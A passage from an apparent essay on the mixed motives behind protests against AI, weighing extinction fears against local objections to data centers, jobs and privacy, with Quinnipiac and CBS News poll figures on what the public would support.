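The other reading is that people come out to protest about jobs, privacy and data centers, under banners supplied by campaigners against extinction. Data centers are especially good targets for protest because a planned building has an address, a developer and a local council that can refuse permission. Among people who opposed a data center near their home, 72 percent told Quinnipiac that electricity costs were part of the reason, 64 percent mentioned water use and 41 percent noise. Like the nonsmokers who joined GASP, these opponents don't have to believe a forecast, because they are objecting to something that affects them now.

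Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that fear of extinction and opposition to data centers are "two distinct channels of opposition" to the same technology. But in the CBS News survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects, which suggests that worries about AI overlap more than this division implies. Some marchers may fear both losing their jobs and AI killing everyone, and they might struggle to say which fear made them join.

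Organizers could ask every tenth marcher whether they would have come if the march had been only about extinction, and then ask the same about jobs, privacy and data centers. If most would have come for extinction alone, campaigners could drop the other complaints and keep most of the crowd. Otherwise, the campaign would be relying on people who want something else.

Until somebody does this, other grievances seem more likely to dominate, because more people share them and several already affect people. The warnings may still matter a great deal to the small number of people who organize the events.

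A mixed crowd also has to agree on what to ask for. The public would accept quite strong demands. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety. Independent safety standards had the support of 86 percent, even if they slowed development. But CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because of a belief that the United States had to compete with China and partly because of hopes for medical breakthroughs.

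Opponents of a data center can win without any of these measures. If a company gives up on one site and builds in the next county, the neighbors who marched get what they wanted, but the company can still train the same system a few miles away.
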